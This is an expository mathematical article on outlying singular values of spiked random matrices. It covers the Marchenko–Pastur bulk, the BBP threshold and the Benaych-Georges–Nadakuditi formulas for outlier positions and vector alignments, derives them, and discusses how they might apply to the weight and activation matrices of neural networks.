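# Outlying singular values of low-rank signals in random matrices, and what they show about learned representations

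## Singular values, random matrices and learned representations

Random matrix theory is the study of large matrices whose entries are random numbers, especially where their eigenvalues and singular values fall as the matrices grow. One branch deals with matrices that are mostly noise but contain a few patterns. When a pattern is stronger than a certain threshold, one singular value separates from the rest, and the corresponding direction points partly along the pattern. Below the threshold, the largest singular value sits where noise alone would have put it. Later work relies most on theorems from two papers by Florent Benaych-Georges and Raj Rao Nadakuditi. The 2009 paper, *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, covers symmetric matrices, and the 2012 paper, *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (first circulated in 2011), covers rectangular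 ones.

Neural networks are a natural place to try these theorems because their weights start random and training adds structure. A trained weight matrix should therefore look like noise plus a few patterns. The matrix of a network's activations, which is usually what people mean by its representation of the data, should look much the same. If so, the outlying singular values reflect what the network has learned, and the theory predicts how strong a learned pattern must be to be detectable.

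### Directions and stretch factors

Take a matrix A with p rows and q columns. It turns a vector of q numbers into a vector of p numbers. Apply it to every vector of length one and the results form an ellipsoid. The half-length of the longest axis is the largest singular value s₁. The direction of that axis is the first left singular vector u₁, and the input that lands on its tip is the first right singular vector v₁. The next-longest axis, at right angles to the first, gives s₂, u₂ and v₂, and so on. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as the sum of these pieces:

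A = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, a table in which every row is a multiple of the same row. If the rows stand for people and the columns for films, each piece represents a single taste. The vector v lists how well each film fits that taste, u lists how much each person shares it, and s measures how strongly it shows in the whole table.

The squared singular values of A are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, so a result about covariance matrices, which have that form, is also a result about singular values. Eckart, Young and Mirsky proved that the first r pieces of the decomposition sum to the best rank-r approximation of A. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give this theorem as one reason the decomposition is used in fields from genomics to information retrieval. But if A is a signal plus noise, its best rank-r approximation may be a poor approximation to the signal.

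### What pure noise looks like

Let Z be a p × q matrix with p ≤ q, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/q. Each row then has length close to 1, so the squared entries add up to about p. The p squared singular values have the same sum, so their average is about 1, though individual values need not be close to 1.

The singular values would all be close to 1 if the rows were exactly at right angles to one another. But the inner product of two random rows has a typical size of 1/√q. This is small, but each row overlaps with p − 1 others, and the effects add up. The average fourth power of the singular values equals the sum of the squared entries of ZZᵀ, divided by p. The diagonal entries contribute about 1 to this and the off-diagonal entries contribute about (p − 1)/q. Since the squared singular values average about 1, their variance is close to c = p/q.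 With 1,000 rows and 2,000 columns the variance is about 0.5, and it stays there for larger matrices with the same proportions.

Marchenko and Pastur found the exact shape of the spread in 1967. As p and q go to infinity with p/q tending to c, the histogram of the singular values of Z settles on the density

f(s) = √(4c − (s² − 1 − c)²) / (πcs)  for s between 1 − √c and 1 + √c,

and on zero everywhere else. This band is the bulk, and 1 + √c is the bulk edge. A square matrix (c = 1) has a bulk from 0 to 2. At c = 0.5 it runs from 0.29 to 1.71, and a matrix of 100 rows and 10,000 columns has one from 0.9 to 1.1.

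A law about the histogram of singular values does not rule out outliers, because a handful of values among thousands barely change the histogram. A separate theorem, which Baik and Silverstein (2004) restate in terms of eigenvalues in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, says that for pure noise the largest and smallest eigenvalues converge to the two edges. So, in the limit, this kind of noise does not produce a singular value that stays a fixed distance above 1 + √c.

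This limit, in which all dimensions grow at fixed ratios, is called the proportional limit. Classical statistics instead fixes the number of variables p and lets the number of observations q grow. Then c goes to zero, the bulk shrinks to the single point 1, and the sample covariance matrix ZZᵀ converges to the true covariance, the identity. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, compare the two limits and point out that in the proportional one the sample covariance never converges in this sense, however large the dataset. They argue that this matters because modern networks have sample sizes, input dimensions and parameter counts that are all large and comparable, and classical intuitions can mislead there.

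### Adding a signal

The signal-plus-noise model puts a few rank-one terms on top of the noise:

M = θ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + θᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ + Z

From here on, u and v are the true directions, and û and v̂ are the observed singular vectors. Each term is a spike, and θ is its strength. The number of spikes r stays fixed while the matrix grows. An observer who sees only M computes its singular values and vectors, and wants to know whether a spike produces an outlier and, if it does, how close û is to u and v̂ is to v. Closeness is usually measured by the alignment, the squared cosine of the angle between the observed and true vectors, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are parallel.

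Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that above the detection threshold, the observed vector lies on a cone around the true one, at a fixed angle that depends on θ. Below the threshold there is no outlier, and the top vector of the observed matrix is essentially random. This change is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

Anyone who has taken a course in numerical analysis might expect older tools to settle the matter. Two of them apply to any perturbation E of any matrix A, and O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give both in convenient form. Weyl's bound limits how far any singular value can move: by no more than ‖E‖, the largest singular value of E. The Davis–Kahan–Wedin theorem limits how far the top singular vector can turn:

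sin(angle) ≤ 2‖E‖/δ,

where δ is the gap between the first and second singular values of A.

For one spike of strength θ = 2 in noise with c = 0.5, the gap δ is 2 and ‖Z‖ is close to 1.71. Weyl's bound places the top singular value of M between 0.29 and 3.71, whereas the exact limit is 2.37. The angle bound limits the sine to 1.71, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. The observed vectors are in fact fairly accurate, with alignments of 0.86 on the left and 0.78 on the right. The angle bound is informative only when θ exceeds 3.41, while outliers appear from about 0.84. It is reasonable for strong signals, where the true sine on the right approaches 1/θ and the bound is 3.41/θ, but it fails for the moderate signals that are in doubt.

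The classical bounds are still correct. *Singular vectors under random perturbation*, a 2010 paper on the same problem, describes them as tight for the worst case, and O'Rourke and colleagues give a two-by-two example of that case. For the diagonal matrix with entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε, a carefully chosen perturbation of size √2·ε turns the top singular vector through 45 degrees, however small ε is. Random noise is not chosen in this way. The noise matrix Z has a large norm, 1 + √c, but the part of it that links one fixed direction u to another fixed direction v, the number uᵀZv, has a typical size of only 1/√q. A bound that depends on the noise only through its norm must also cover the case where all of the noise acts in the most damaging direction.

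O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a 400-by-400 matrix of rank two, with a top singular value of 200 and a gap of 8 to the second, and added noise with entries of ±1. The norm of that noise is about 40, so the classical bound on the sine of the angle between the original and perturbed top singular vectors is 10. But in 400 trials the sine was, with high probability, at most 0.2.

Their own theorems use this to get much better bounds, though with unspecified constants. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that the classical theorem needs a gap of about 157 times the noise norm to guarantee an error of 1%, and they prove a bound that is useful when the gap is only a few times the norm. Their bound still requires a gap of at least four times the norm, which is 6.8 in the example above and far from the threshold. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi point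 out that the theory gives a system of coupled inequalities for general matrices, but if the eigenvectors of the signal and the noise are in generic position relative to each other, there are simple exact answers that hold with probability tending to one.

### From covariance matrices to general noise

Work on the exact answers began because statisticians kept finding sample covariance matrices with most eigenvalues packed together, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, and a few well outside. One example came from 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each measured at 256 points. In 2001 Iain Johnstone proposed the spiked population model to explain this pattern. In the model, all eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix equal 1 except for a fixed, small number.

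Baik, Ben Arous and Péché solved the model for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). The largest sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk if and only if some true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √c. With M samples, it fluctuates from one dataset to the next by an amount of order M^(−2/3) when the largest true eigenvalue is at or below this threshold, and of order M^(−1/2) when it is above. For real data, the case most people care about, they could only conjecture that the threshold was the same. They said they had no intuitive explanation for the value 1 + √c, which came out of the details of the computation.

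Baik and Silverstein, whose paper appeared in print in 2006, removed the restriction to complex Gaussian data. Their limits hold for real or complex entries, Gaussian or not, so long as the fourth moment is finite. (Debashis Paul reached overlapping results for real Gaussian data at the same time.) They also checked the formulas against simulated data, with true eigenvalues of 3 and 4 and half as many variables as samples:

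| | Second-largest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| True covariance | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted for the sample | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Gaussian data, 1,000 variables | 3.78 | 4.59 |
| ±1 data, 1,000 variables | 3.76 | 4.67 |
| Gaussian data, 100 variables | 3.55 | 4.66 |

These are single draws, so the table illustrates the theory but is a weak test of it. In the table, noise inflates both eigenvalues by roughly the amounts the theory predicts, even with 100 variables.

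The results above assumed one particular kind of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi extended them, first for eigenvalues and then for singular values, to noise whose bulk can have almost any shape. The threshold, the position of the outlier and the alignment then all follow from the limiting distribution of the noise's singular values. This generality matters for neural networks because their bulks are often not Marchenko–Pastur.

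### The matrices inside a network

The simplest network in this literature has two layers. An input x of dimension d goes to N neurons. Neuron j computes σ(wⱼ·x), where wⱼ is its weight vector and σ is a nonlinear activation function such as tanh. The output is a weighted sum of the N results.

The weight matrix W collects the vectors wⱼ and starts out random. The gradient is a matrix of the same shape whose entries give the change to each weight that would reduce the error fastest. The feature matrix has one row for each of the n training examples and one column for each neuron, and its entries are the activations. Multiplying the feature matrix, suitably scaled, by its own transpose gives the conjugate kernel, an n-by-n matrix that measures how similar the network's activations are for each pair of examples. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*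 (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) defines the kernel for every layer of a deep network, with the examples in columns instead of rows.

Each right singular vector of the feature matrix is a weighted combination of neurons, and the matching left singular vector gives every example a score on that combination. When these scores correlate with the labels, a linear output layer can use them to predict the labels.

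If the first layer keeps its random weights and only the output layer learns, the network is a random-feature model. This is the standard baseline because its features do not depend on the task. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also contrasts fixed features with features that depend on the data, and treats a rank-one signal in high-dimensional noise as the canonical model for such structure. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work had shown that when the target function is low-dimensional, the first gradient updates of a two-layer network have low rank. The updated weights are then the random starting weights plus a few spikes, which has the form of the signal-plus-noise model. The model does not fit exactly, because the gradient depends on the starting weights, whereas Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume that signal and noise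 are independent.

An outlier does not always mean that a network has learned something. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) uses the activations of a random first layer as its main example of a spiked matrix. The ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs are never negative and average about 0.4 for standard Gaussian inputs. The feature matrix therefore contains a constant matrix, which has rank one. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 neurons, this constant matrix has a singular value of about 400, several times the bulk edge, before any training.

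The sections below present the evidence on how far the theory applies to networks, running from proof towards measurement. General theorems hold for any matrix that meets their conditions, but leave open whether a network's matrices do. Theorems about networks settle this for particular cases, mostly two-layer networks with random weights or after a single gradient step. For longer training, physicists and others rely on calculations that lack full proof but agree with simulations. Measurements on trained networks test the theory where it is meant to apply, but nobody planted the spike in these networks, so there is no true direction to compute an alignment with.

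## The theorems of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi

The 2011 theorems of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the limit of the largest singular value of M = θuvᵀ + Z and the alignment of û with u and of v̂ with v. Z no longer needs independent entries. It can be any p × q random matrix, with p ≤ q, whose singular value distribution converges to a fixed distribution μ as the matrix grows. This distribution must have a finite upper edge b, and the largest singular value of Z must converge to b.

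The signal must be independent of the noise and have no special orientation relative to it. In the paper, the entries of u and v are independent draws from one light-tailed distribution, scaled so that each vector has length close to 1. The signal can also be fixed if the noise is rotationally invariant, as Gaussian noise is, meaning that rotating its rows or columns leaves its distribution unchanged.

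### The formulas

The noise enters only through two functions of a number z above the bulk edge. The first is the average of z/(z² − t²) over noise singular values t:

φ(z) = ∫ z/(z² − t²) dμ(t)

The second is the same average on the longer side of the matrix. The vector v has q coordinates, but Z has only p singular values, so q − p directions on that side meet no noise at all and count as t = 0:

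φ̃(z) = cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z

The product of the two is the D-transform of the noise, D(z) = φ(z)φ̃(z). It decreases steadily from its value at the edge, D(b⁺), towards zero as z grows. The theorems for one spike are then:

- The detection threshold is θ̄ = D(b⁺)^(−1/2).
- If θ > θ̄, the largest singular value of M converges to ρ = D⁻¹(1/θ²), which is the point above b where D equals 1/θ². Otherwise it converges to b.
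- If θ > θ̄, the left alignment (uᵀû)² converges to −2φ(ρ)/(θ²D′(ρ)), and the right alignment (vᵀv̂)² converges to −2φ̃(ρ)/(θ²D′(ρ)). Both are positive because D′ is negative.
- If θ ≤ θ̄, both alignments converge to 0, provided that the slope of φ is infinite at the edge.

The slope condition and the threshold both depend on how the density of μ behaves near b. If the density scales like (b − t)^κ as t approaches b, the threshold is positive exactly when κ > 0, and the slope condition holds exactly when κ ≤ 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law has κ = 1/2, so its threshold is positive and it satisfies the slope condition.

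With several spikes, each one above the threshold produces its own outlier at D⁻¹(1/θᵢ²), as if the others were absent. The observed vector for one spike is asymptotically orthogonal to the true vectors of spikes with different strengths. If two spikes have the same strength, the theorem gives only the alignment of each observed vector with the plane that the two true vectors span, because equal singular values do not determine individual directions even without noise.

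### Deriving the position of the outlier

First, Weyl's interlacing inequalities imply that adding a rank-one term to Z moves each singular value no further than its neighbours in the ordering. The second singular value of M therefore lies between the first and third of Z, which both converge to b. Only the largest singular value of M can escape, and only upwards. With r spikes, at most r singular values can escape.

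Now suppose z is a singular value of M, with unit vectors û and v̂, so that Mv̂ = zû and Mᵀû = zv̂. Let α = uᵀû and β = vᵀv̂ be the two overlaps whose squares are the alignments. Substituting M = θuvᵀ + Z gives

zû = θβu + Zv̂
zv̂ = θαv + Zᵀû

Multiply the first equation by z and insert the second. If z is not itself a singular value of Z, the matrix z²I − ZZᵀ has an inverse, and

û = (z²I − ZZᵀ)⁻¹(zθβu + θαZv)

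The same steps give v̂ = (z²I − ZᵀZ)⁻¹(zθαv + θβZᵀu). The right-hand sides contain the noise, the signal, and only two unknown numbers, α and β. Taking the inner product of the first with u and of the second with v leaves two equations in two unknowns:

α = θβA + θαC
β = θαB + θβC

where

A = z uᵀ(z²I − ZZᵀ)⁻¹u
B = z vᵀ(z²I − ZᵀZ)⁻¹v
C = uᵀ(z²I − ZZᵀ)⁻¹Zv

The overlaps cannot both be zero, since û would then be zero too. So the equations need a non-zero solution, and they have one only when

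AB = (1/θ − C)²

This holds exactly when the 2 × 2 matrix with A and B on the diagonal and C − 1/θ off the diagonal is singular. The condition is exact for a matrix of any size, and it reduces an eigenvalue problem with thousands of dimensions to a 2 × 2 determinant. With r spikes, the same reduction gives a 2r × 2r matrix. *The outliers among the singular values of large rectangular random matrices* (Chapon, Couillet and colleagues, 2012) starts from the same reduction for noise whose columns may have unequal variances.

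If u has coordinates uₖ in the basis of left singular vectors of Z, then A is the sum of uₖ² · z/(z² − sₖ²) over the noise singular values sₖ. Because u points in no special direction, each uₖ² is about 1/p on average, so the sum is close to the plain average φ(z). By the same argument, B is close to φ̃(z). The terms of C contain products uₖvₖ, which have random signs and size about 1/√(pq). The p terms therefore add up to only about 1/√q, and C vanishes in the limit. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that the probability of a fixed-size deviation in any of these quantities shrinks faster than any power of 1/p.

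The condition for an outlier at z then becomes D(z) = φ(z)φ̃(z) = 1/θ². Since D decreases from D(b⁺) to zero above the edge, this equation has exactly one solution there when 1/θ² < D(b⁺) and none otherwise, so the threshold is 1/θ² = D(b⁺).

A function can be close to its limit and still have extra roots, so the proof must rule these out. The determinant has only real roots, because singular values are real, and it converges uniformly on any region of the complex plane a fixed distance from the bulk. For a large matrix, it therefore has the same number of roots inside a small circle as its limit does.

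### Deriving the alignments

At the outlier, the first of the two equations becomes α = θφ(ρ)β. Together with θ²φ(ρ)φ̃(ρ) = 1, this fixes the ratio of the alignments:

α²/β² = φ(ρ)/φ̃(ρ)

The length of û supplies the missing scale. Setting the squared length of the formula for û equal to 1, and dropping the cross terms, which vanish for the same reason as C, gives

1 = θ²β² · (average of ρ²/(ρ² − t²)² over the p singular values) + θ²α² · (average of t²/(ρ² − t²)² over the same values and q − p zeros)

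By direct differentiation of φ and φ̃, the first average equals (φ/ρ − φ′)/2 and the second equals −(φ̃/ρ + φ̃′)/2. After substituting α² = β²φ/φ̃, the terms with ρ cancel:

1 = −θ²β²(φ′φ̃ + φφ̃′)/(2φ̃) = −θ²β²D′(ρ)/(2φ̃(ρ))

Solving for β² gives the right alignment, and the ratio then gives the left one. When the slope D′(ρ) in the denominator is large in magnitude, many noise singular values lie close to the outlier, so a small change in θ barely moves it, and û mixes with their singular vectors.

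### Why there is a threshold

In a finite matrix, the equation AB = (1/θ − C)² can have a solution just above s₁(Z), the largest singular value of the noise, even when θ is very small. As z decreases towards s₁(Z), the terms with z² − s₁² in their denominators diverge, and whether the equation has a solution there depends on how the spike is oriented relative to the noise's top singular vectors. To first order, a very weak spike changes the top singular value by θ times the overlap of u with the noise's top left singular vector times the overlap of v with its top right singular vector. For a randomly oriented spike, this product is as likely to be negative as positive, so the top singular value is as likely to fall a little as to rise.

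But the terms that blow up have weights of at most about 1/p. When z is a fixed distance above the edge b, they contribute almost nothing, and the average depends on how many noise singular values lie near b. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the density falls to zero at the edge, so the average stays finite as z approaches b. If a spike has 1/θ² above D(b⁺), the equation has no solution at any fixed distance above the bulk. Any solution that exists lies close to s₁(Z) and converges to b as the matrix grows. In their 2009 paper, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi presented the eigenvalue version of this argument as the transparent explanation that Baik, Ben Arous and Péché had been looking for.

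The function D⁻¹ is also used in free probability, which describes the spectra of combinations of large independent matrices. There it determines the singular value distribution of the sum of two randomly rotated rectangular matrices.

### Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise with variance 1/q, the Marchenko–Pastur law is equivalent to one algebraic relation, zφ(z) = 1 + D(z). The definition of φ̃ then gives zφ̃(z) = 1 + cD(z). Multiplying the two,

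z²D = (1 + D)(1 + cD)

Setting D = 1/θ² gives the position of the outlier immediately:

ρ = √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)/θ²)

The D-transform at the edge is 1/√c, so the threshold is θ̄ = c^(1/4). Differentiating the relation gives D′(ρ) = −2ρ/(θ⁴ − c), and the general alignment formulas become

left alignment = 1 − c(1 + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + c))
right alignment = 1 − (c + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + 1))

These results include the older ones for covariance matrices. If the entries of v are independent Gaussians, the columns of M, rescaled by √q, are samples from a distribution whose covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + θ² and the rest equal to 1. The condition θ > c^(1/4) is then equivalent to this eigenvalue exceeding 1 + √c, the threshold that Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found.

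When c = 0.25, as with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the bulk edge is 1.5 and D at the edge is 2, so the threshold is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Left alignment | Right alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.50 (edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.502 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3.21 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A spike with θ = 0.6 would need D = 2.78, which is larger than D ever gets for this noise, so it produces no outlier. A spike with θ = 1 needs D = 1, which puts the outlier at 1.58, and a spike with θ = 2 needs D = 0.25, which puts it at 2.30. The outlier is always larger than θ, and people correct for this by inverting the formula when they estimate θ from an observed matrix.

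The outlier formula is valid only above the threshold. At θ = 0.6, which is below it, the formula still returns 1.52, which looks like a small outlier. This happens because the formula gives the same value for θ and √c/θ, here 0.6 and 0.83, and only the larger of the two produces an outlier. The left alignment formula is less misleading because it is negative at θ = 0.6.

The row for θ = 0.75 shows how slowly an outlier emerges. Rearranging the formula gives

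ρ² − (1 + √c)² = (θ − √c/θ)²

so the distance from the edge grows with the square of the excess over the threshold, whereas the alignments grow in direct proportion to it. At θ = 0.75 the observed left vector already has an alignment of 0.15, but the outlier stands only 0.002 above the edge. The top singular value of pure noise varies from one draw to the next by an amount of order q^(−2/3), which is 0.004 for q = 4,000. Nobody could pick out this outlier by eye in a matrix of that size. The threshold is sharp only in the limit, and in practice a spike has to be some way above it before its singular value is visibly separate.

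For square matrices, the formulas simplify to an outlier at θ + 1/θ and an alignment of 1 − 1/θ² for both the left and right singular vectors. *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values* (2014) simulates a 100 × 100 example with two spikes of strengths 2.5 and 1.7 and a bulk that ends close to 2. The formulas give outliers at 2.90 and 2.29, with alignments of 0.84 and 0.65.

### Why the shorter side does better

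At θ = 1 in the table, the alignment is 0.60 for the left vector, which has 1,000 coordinates, and only 0.375 for the right vector, which has 4,000. Both estimates come from the same matrix and spike, so the difference must come from the dimensions.

If v were known, the natural estimate of u would be Mv = θu + Zv. The error Zv has p entries of variance 1/q, so its squared length is about p/q = c, and the alignment would be θ²/(θ² + c). If u were known instead, the estimate of v would be Mᵀu = θv + Zᵀu. This error has q entries of variance 1/q, so its squared length is about 1, and the alignment would be θ²/(θ² + 1). The variance per entry is the same in both cases, so the longer vector has the larger total error.

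The exact formulas are these two expressions with a common correction:

left alignment = θ²/(θ² + c) · (1 − c/θ⁴)
right alignment = θ²/(θ² + 1) · (1 − c/θ⁴)

Not knowing either vector in advance multiplies the squared overlaps by 1 − c/θ⁴. This factor is zero at the threshold and close to 1 for strong spikes. At c = 0.25 and θ = 1 it equals 0.75, which reduces the squared overlaps from 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.375.

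The shorter side also has the advantage when the noise is not Gaussian. The ratio of the alignments is φ(ρ)/φ̃(ρ), and the definition of φ̃ gives φ − φ̃ = (1 − c)(φ − 1/ρ). The average φ exceeds 1/ρ whenever there is noise, so the left alignment is larger if p < q. If the theorem applies to a feature matrix with 1,000 examples and 4,000 neurons, the scores of the examples are easier to recover than the combination of neurons.

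Feldman (2021), in *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios*, studied very long matrices by letting c go to zero as the matrix grows, which the usual proportional limit does not allow. The bulk then shrinks to the single point 1, but a transition still occurs at θ = c^(1/4). If θ = τc^(1/4) with τ fixed, the left alignment tends to 1 − 1/τ⁴ for τ > 1, and the right alignment tends to zero for every τ.

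Feldman mentions a genetic dataset of 3,000 people and 250,000 measurements, for which c is 0.012 and the threshold is 0.33. The Gaussian formulas give a left alignment of 0.77 and a right alignment of 0.16 for a spike of strength 0.5 in a matrix of that shape. The top singular vectors would show fairly well which people share the pattern, but only poorly which measurements make it up.

Even strong spikes leave some error when it is measured on the scale of the signal. Vianna (2026), in *An Exact Tail Condition for the Largest Error*, multiplies the left error, 1 minus the alignment, by θ². This gives the squared error that remains after projecting the true signal onto û. Above the threshold it tends to c(1 + θ²)/(c + θ²). For c = 0.25, it falls from 0.5 at the threshold towards 0.25 as θ grows, while the corresponding right error rises from 0.5 towards 1. Vianna proves that the largest value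 of the scaled left error over all strengths converges to the greater of c and √c, under a condition on the noise slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment.

### Noise that hides nothing

The threshold might seem to depend on the total amount of noise, but it depends on the shape of the bulk. The clearest example in the 2011 paper is a noise matrix O drawn uniformly from all orthogonal p × p matrices, which mathematicians call Haar-distributed. All of its singular values equal 1. The average squared singular value is therefore 1, the same as for square Gaussian noise, which has a threshold of 1. For orthogonal noise D(z) = z²/(z² − 1)², which is infinite at the edge, so the threshold is zero. Every positive θ produces an outlier, at

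ρ = (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2

A direct calculation shows why. Let w = Ov. Then

MMᵀ = I + θ(uwᵀ + wuᵀ) + θ²uuᵀ

Outside the plane of u and w, this matrix is the identity, so all but two singular values are exactly 1. The vectors u and w are nearly at right angles when p is large, so inside their plane MMᵀ is approximately the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1 + θ², θ) and (θ, 1). Its determinant is 1, so its eigenvalues multiply to 1, with one above 1 and the other below. With θ = 0.6, the largest singular value is about 1.34 and the smallest about 0.74.

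For this noise, whose singular values are all equal, the general alignment formula gives ρ²/(1 + ρ²). This is 0.64 at θ = 0.6 and 0.52 at θ = 0.1, and it tends to one half as θ shrinks to zero, so even a very weak spike leaves the observed singular vector substantially aligned with the true one. This happens because the noise has no preferred directions, so the spike determines the top singular direction. Gaussian noise has a spread-out bulk of singular values and a top singular vector of its own, so a spike must be strong enough to stand out from the bulk. Predicting whether a pattern is detectable in a trained network therefore requires the distribution of the noise singular values near the upper edge of the bulk, not just a single noise level.

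### Below the bulk and between bulks

For square matrices, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove a matching theorem about the smallest singular value when the noise singular values stay above some a > 0. If θ exceeds 1/|φ(a⁻)|, a spike pushes the smallest singular value down to the point ρ in (0, a) where φ(ρ) = −1/θ, and both alignments tend to −1/(θ²φ′(ρ)). Otherwise the smallest singular value stays at a. The printed theorem omits the minus sign and, in the alignments, the θ², but the paper's orthogonal example agrees with the sign given here. In that example, the alignment of the bottom vector is 1/(1 + s₁²), where s₁ is the top outlier. The top and bottom alignments therefore add up to 1, and the true direction lies in the plane of the two observed vectors.

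The proof does not extend to rectangular matrices because D is no longer monotonic below the bulk, where φ is negative but the q − p noiseless directions add a positive term to φ̃. The square theorem does not help with Gaussian noise either, because the bulk of a square Gaussian matrix reaches down to zero. Chapon and colleagues prove that for complex Gaussian noise of any shape, even with unequal column variances, a fixed number of spikes never creates an outlier between zero and the lowest part of the bulk.

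Unequal variances can split the bulk into separate pieces, and a spike can then place an outlier in a gap between them. Chapon and colleagues prove that r spikes produce at most r outliers in any one gap. Looking only above the top edge would miss these outliers.

### How far a single matrix strays from the limit

The limits describe infinitely large matrices, but an observer has one finite matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that for a single spike above the threshold, the largest singular value varies around ρ by an amount of order 1/√p, and that this variation is Gaussian in the limit. They assume that the noise spectrum converges faster than 1/√p and that the entries of the signal vectors have the same fourth moment as a Gaussian. The variance is larger if u and v are random vectors whose lengths are only approximately 1, because the spike's effective strength then varies too.

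Chapon and colleagues give a variance for complex Gaussian noise and a fixed signal. When all noise entries have variance 1/q, their formula reduces to

variance of √q(s₁² − ρ²) → (1 + c + 2θ²)(θ⁴ − c)/θ⁴

For real noise the variance is twice as large. With c = 0.25, θ = 1 and q = 4,000, the standard deviation of the outlier itself is then about 0.011. The outlier is expected at 1.58, about seven standard deviations above the edge, so a spike of this strength is easy to see in one matrix of this size. The variance given by the formula tends to zero at the threshold, where the q^(−2/3) variation of the edge replaces the Gaussian variation.

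The alignments also vary around their predicted values, by an amount of order 1/√q. Bao, Ding and Wang (2018), in *Singular vector and singular subspace distribution for the matrix denoising model*, found the limiting distribution of the right alignment. Applying their result to the transposed matrix gives the distribution of the left alignment. For real Gaussian noise in the example above, their formula gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 around 0.375.

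The variation is Gaussian if the noise is Gaussian, or if at least one of u and v is spread out, with no single entry that stays large as the matrix grows. If both vectors are concentrated on one coordinate, the whole signal sits in one entry of the matrix. The noise in that entry doesn't average out, so the distribution of the alignment depends on the distribution of that noise. Chapon and colleagues point to the same problem for the position of the outlier.

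### The 2009 theorem for symmetric matrices

The earlier paper treats X + θuuᵀ, where X is a symmetric noise matrix with bulk edge b. The derivation is shorter because only one vector is involved. A number z outside the spectrum of X is an eigenvalue of the sum if and only if

θ uᵀ(zI − X)⁻¹u = 1

For a randomly oriented u, the left side is close to θG(z), where G(z) = ∫ 1/(z − t) dμ(t) is the Cauchy transform of the noise eigenvalues. The outlier is therefore at ρ = G⁻¹(1/θ), the threshold is 1/G(b⁺), and the single alignment is −1/(θ²G′(ρ)). The symmetric theorem uses one average instead of the rectangular theorem's product of two, one for each side of the matrix.

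Spikes in a symmetric matrix can also be negative, and a sufficiently negative one produces an outlier below the bulk. For symmetric Gaussian noise with a bulk from −2σ to 2σ, the outlier is at θ + σ²/θ when |θ| > σ, with an alignment of 1 − σ²/θ². With σ = 1, a spike of 2 gives an outlier at 2.5 and a spike of −2 gives one at −2.5, both with an alignment of 0.75. The sign of a spike has no such effect in a rectangular matrix, because replacing u by −u reverses the sign.

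The 2011 proof uses a standard way to turn singular values into eigenvalues. The symmetric matrix with M in its upper right block, Mᵀ in its lower left and zeros elsewhere has the singular values of M among its eigenvalues. The 2011 result still does not follow from the 2009 theorem, which requires the noise or the signal to be rotationally invariant in the full (p + q)-dimensional space. The zero blocks rule that out, so the averages over the p and q dimensions have to be taken separately. The two averages coincide only for square matrices. In that case D = φ², and the condition for an outlier is φ(z) = 1/θ, which has the same form as in the symmetric case. This is why the formulas for square Gaussian noise match those for symmetric Gaussian noise with σ = 1.

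The 2009 paper also has a multiplicative version, for X(I + P) with P of low rank, which covers sample covariance matrices. Its Gaussian formulas agree with the rectangular ones. With c = 0.25 and a true covariance eigenvalue of 2 (θ = 1), the sample eigenvalue tends to 2.5, the square of the singular value 1.58, and the alignment of its eigenvector tends to 0.60. The covariance version has no counterpart to the 0.375 for the right singular vector, because it treats the columns as random samples with no fixed direction v. For Gaussian noise, the formula for the right singular vectors was new in the 2011 paper.

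## What the theorems assume, and what is proved when an assumption fails

The derivation above reduced a problem with thousands of dimensions to a 2 × 2 determinant, then replaced its three random quantities, A, B and C, with φ(z), φ̃(z) and zero. Each assumption in the 2011 theorem justifies one of these steps. For most of them, later work has established what happens when the assumption fails.

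### What each assumption does in the proof

The noise must have a limiting bulk with a finite edge because φ and φ̃ are averages over that bulk. Without a limit, D keeps changing as the matrix grows, and the equation D(z) = 1/θ² has no fixed solution. Noise with very heavy-tailed entries violates this assumption, and some trained weight matrices have spectra that look heavy-tailed.

The largest singular value of the noise matrix Z must also converge to the bulk edge b. This does not follow from the histogram of Z's singular values converging to a limit. The determinant used in the proof identifies only the singular values of M that are not also singular values of Z, so the proof requires Z to have no singular values above b + ε for any fixed ε > 0, once the matrices are large enough. Otherwise M can have outliers that do not come from a spike.

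*Blind Noise Equalization for Large Data Matrices under General Variance Profiles* (Landa, Strino and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a case by adding a signal of rank 20 to a 1,000 × 2,000 noise matrix whose variance differs between blocks and is especially high in ten rows and ten columns. The observed matrix has 31 eigenvalues above the edge of the main bulk, and the largest of them matches the largest eigenvalue of the noise alone. Ten of the 20 true spikes are too weak to reach the edge. Counting outliers would therefore give 31 patterns instead of 20, and some of those 31 would be noise.

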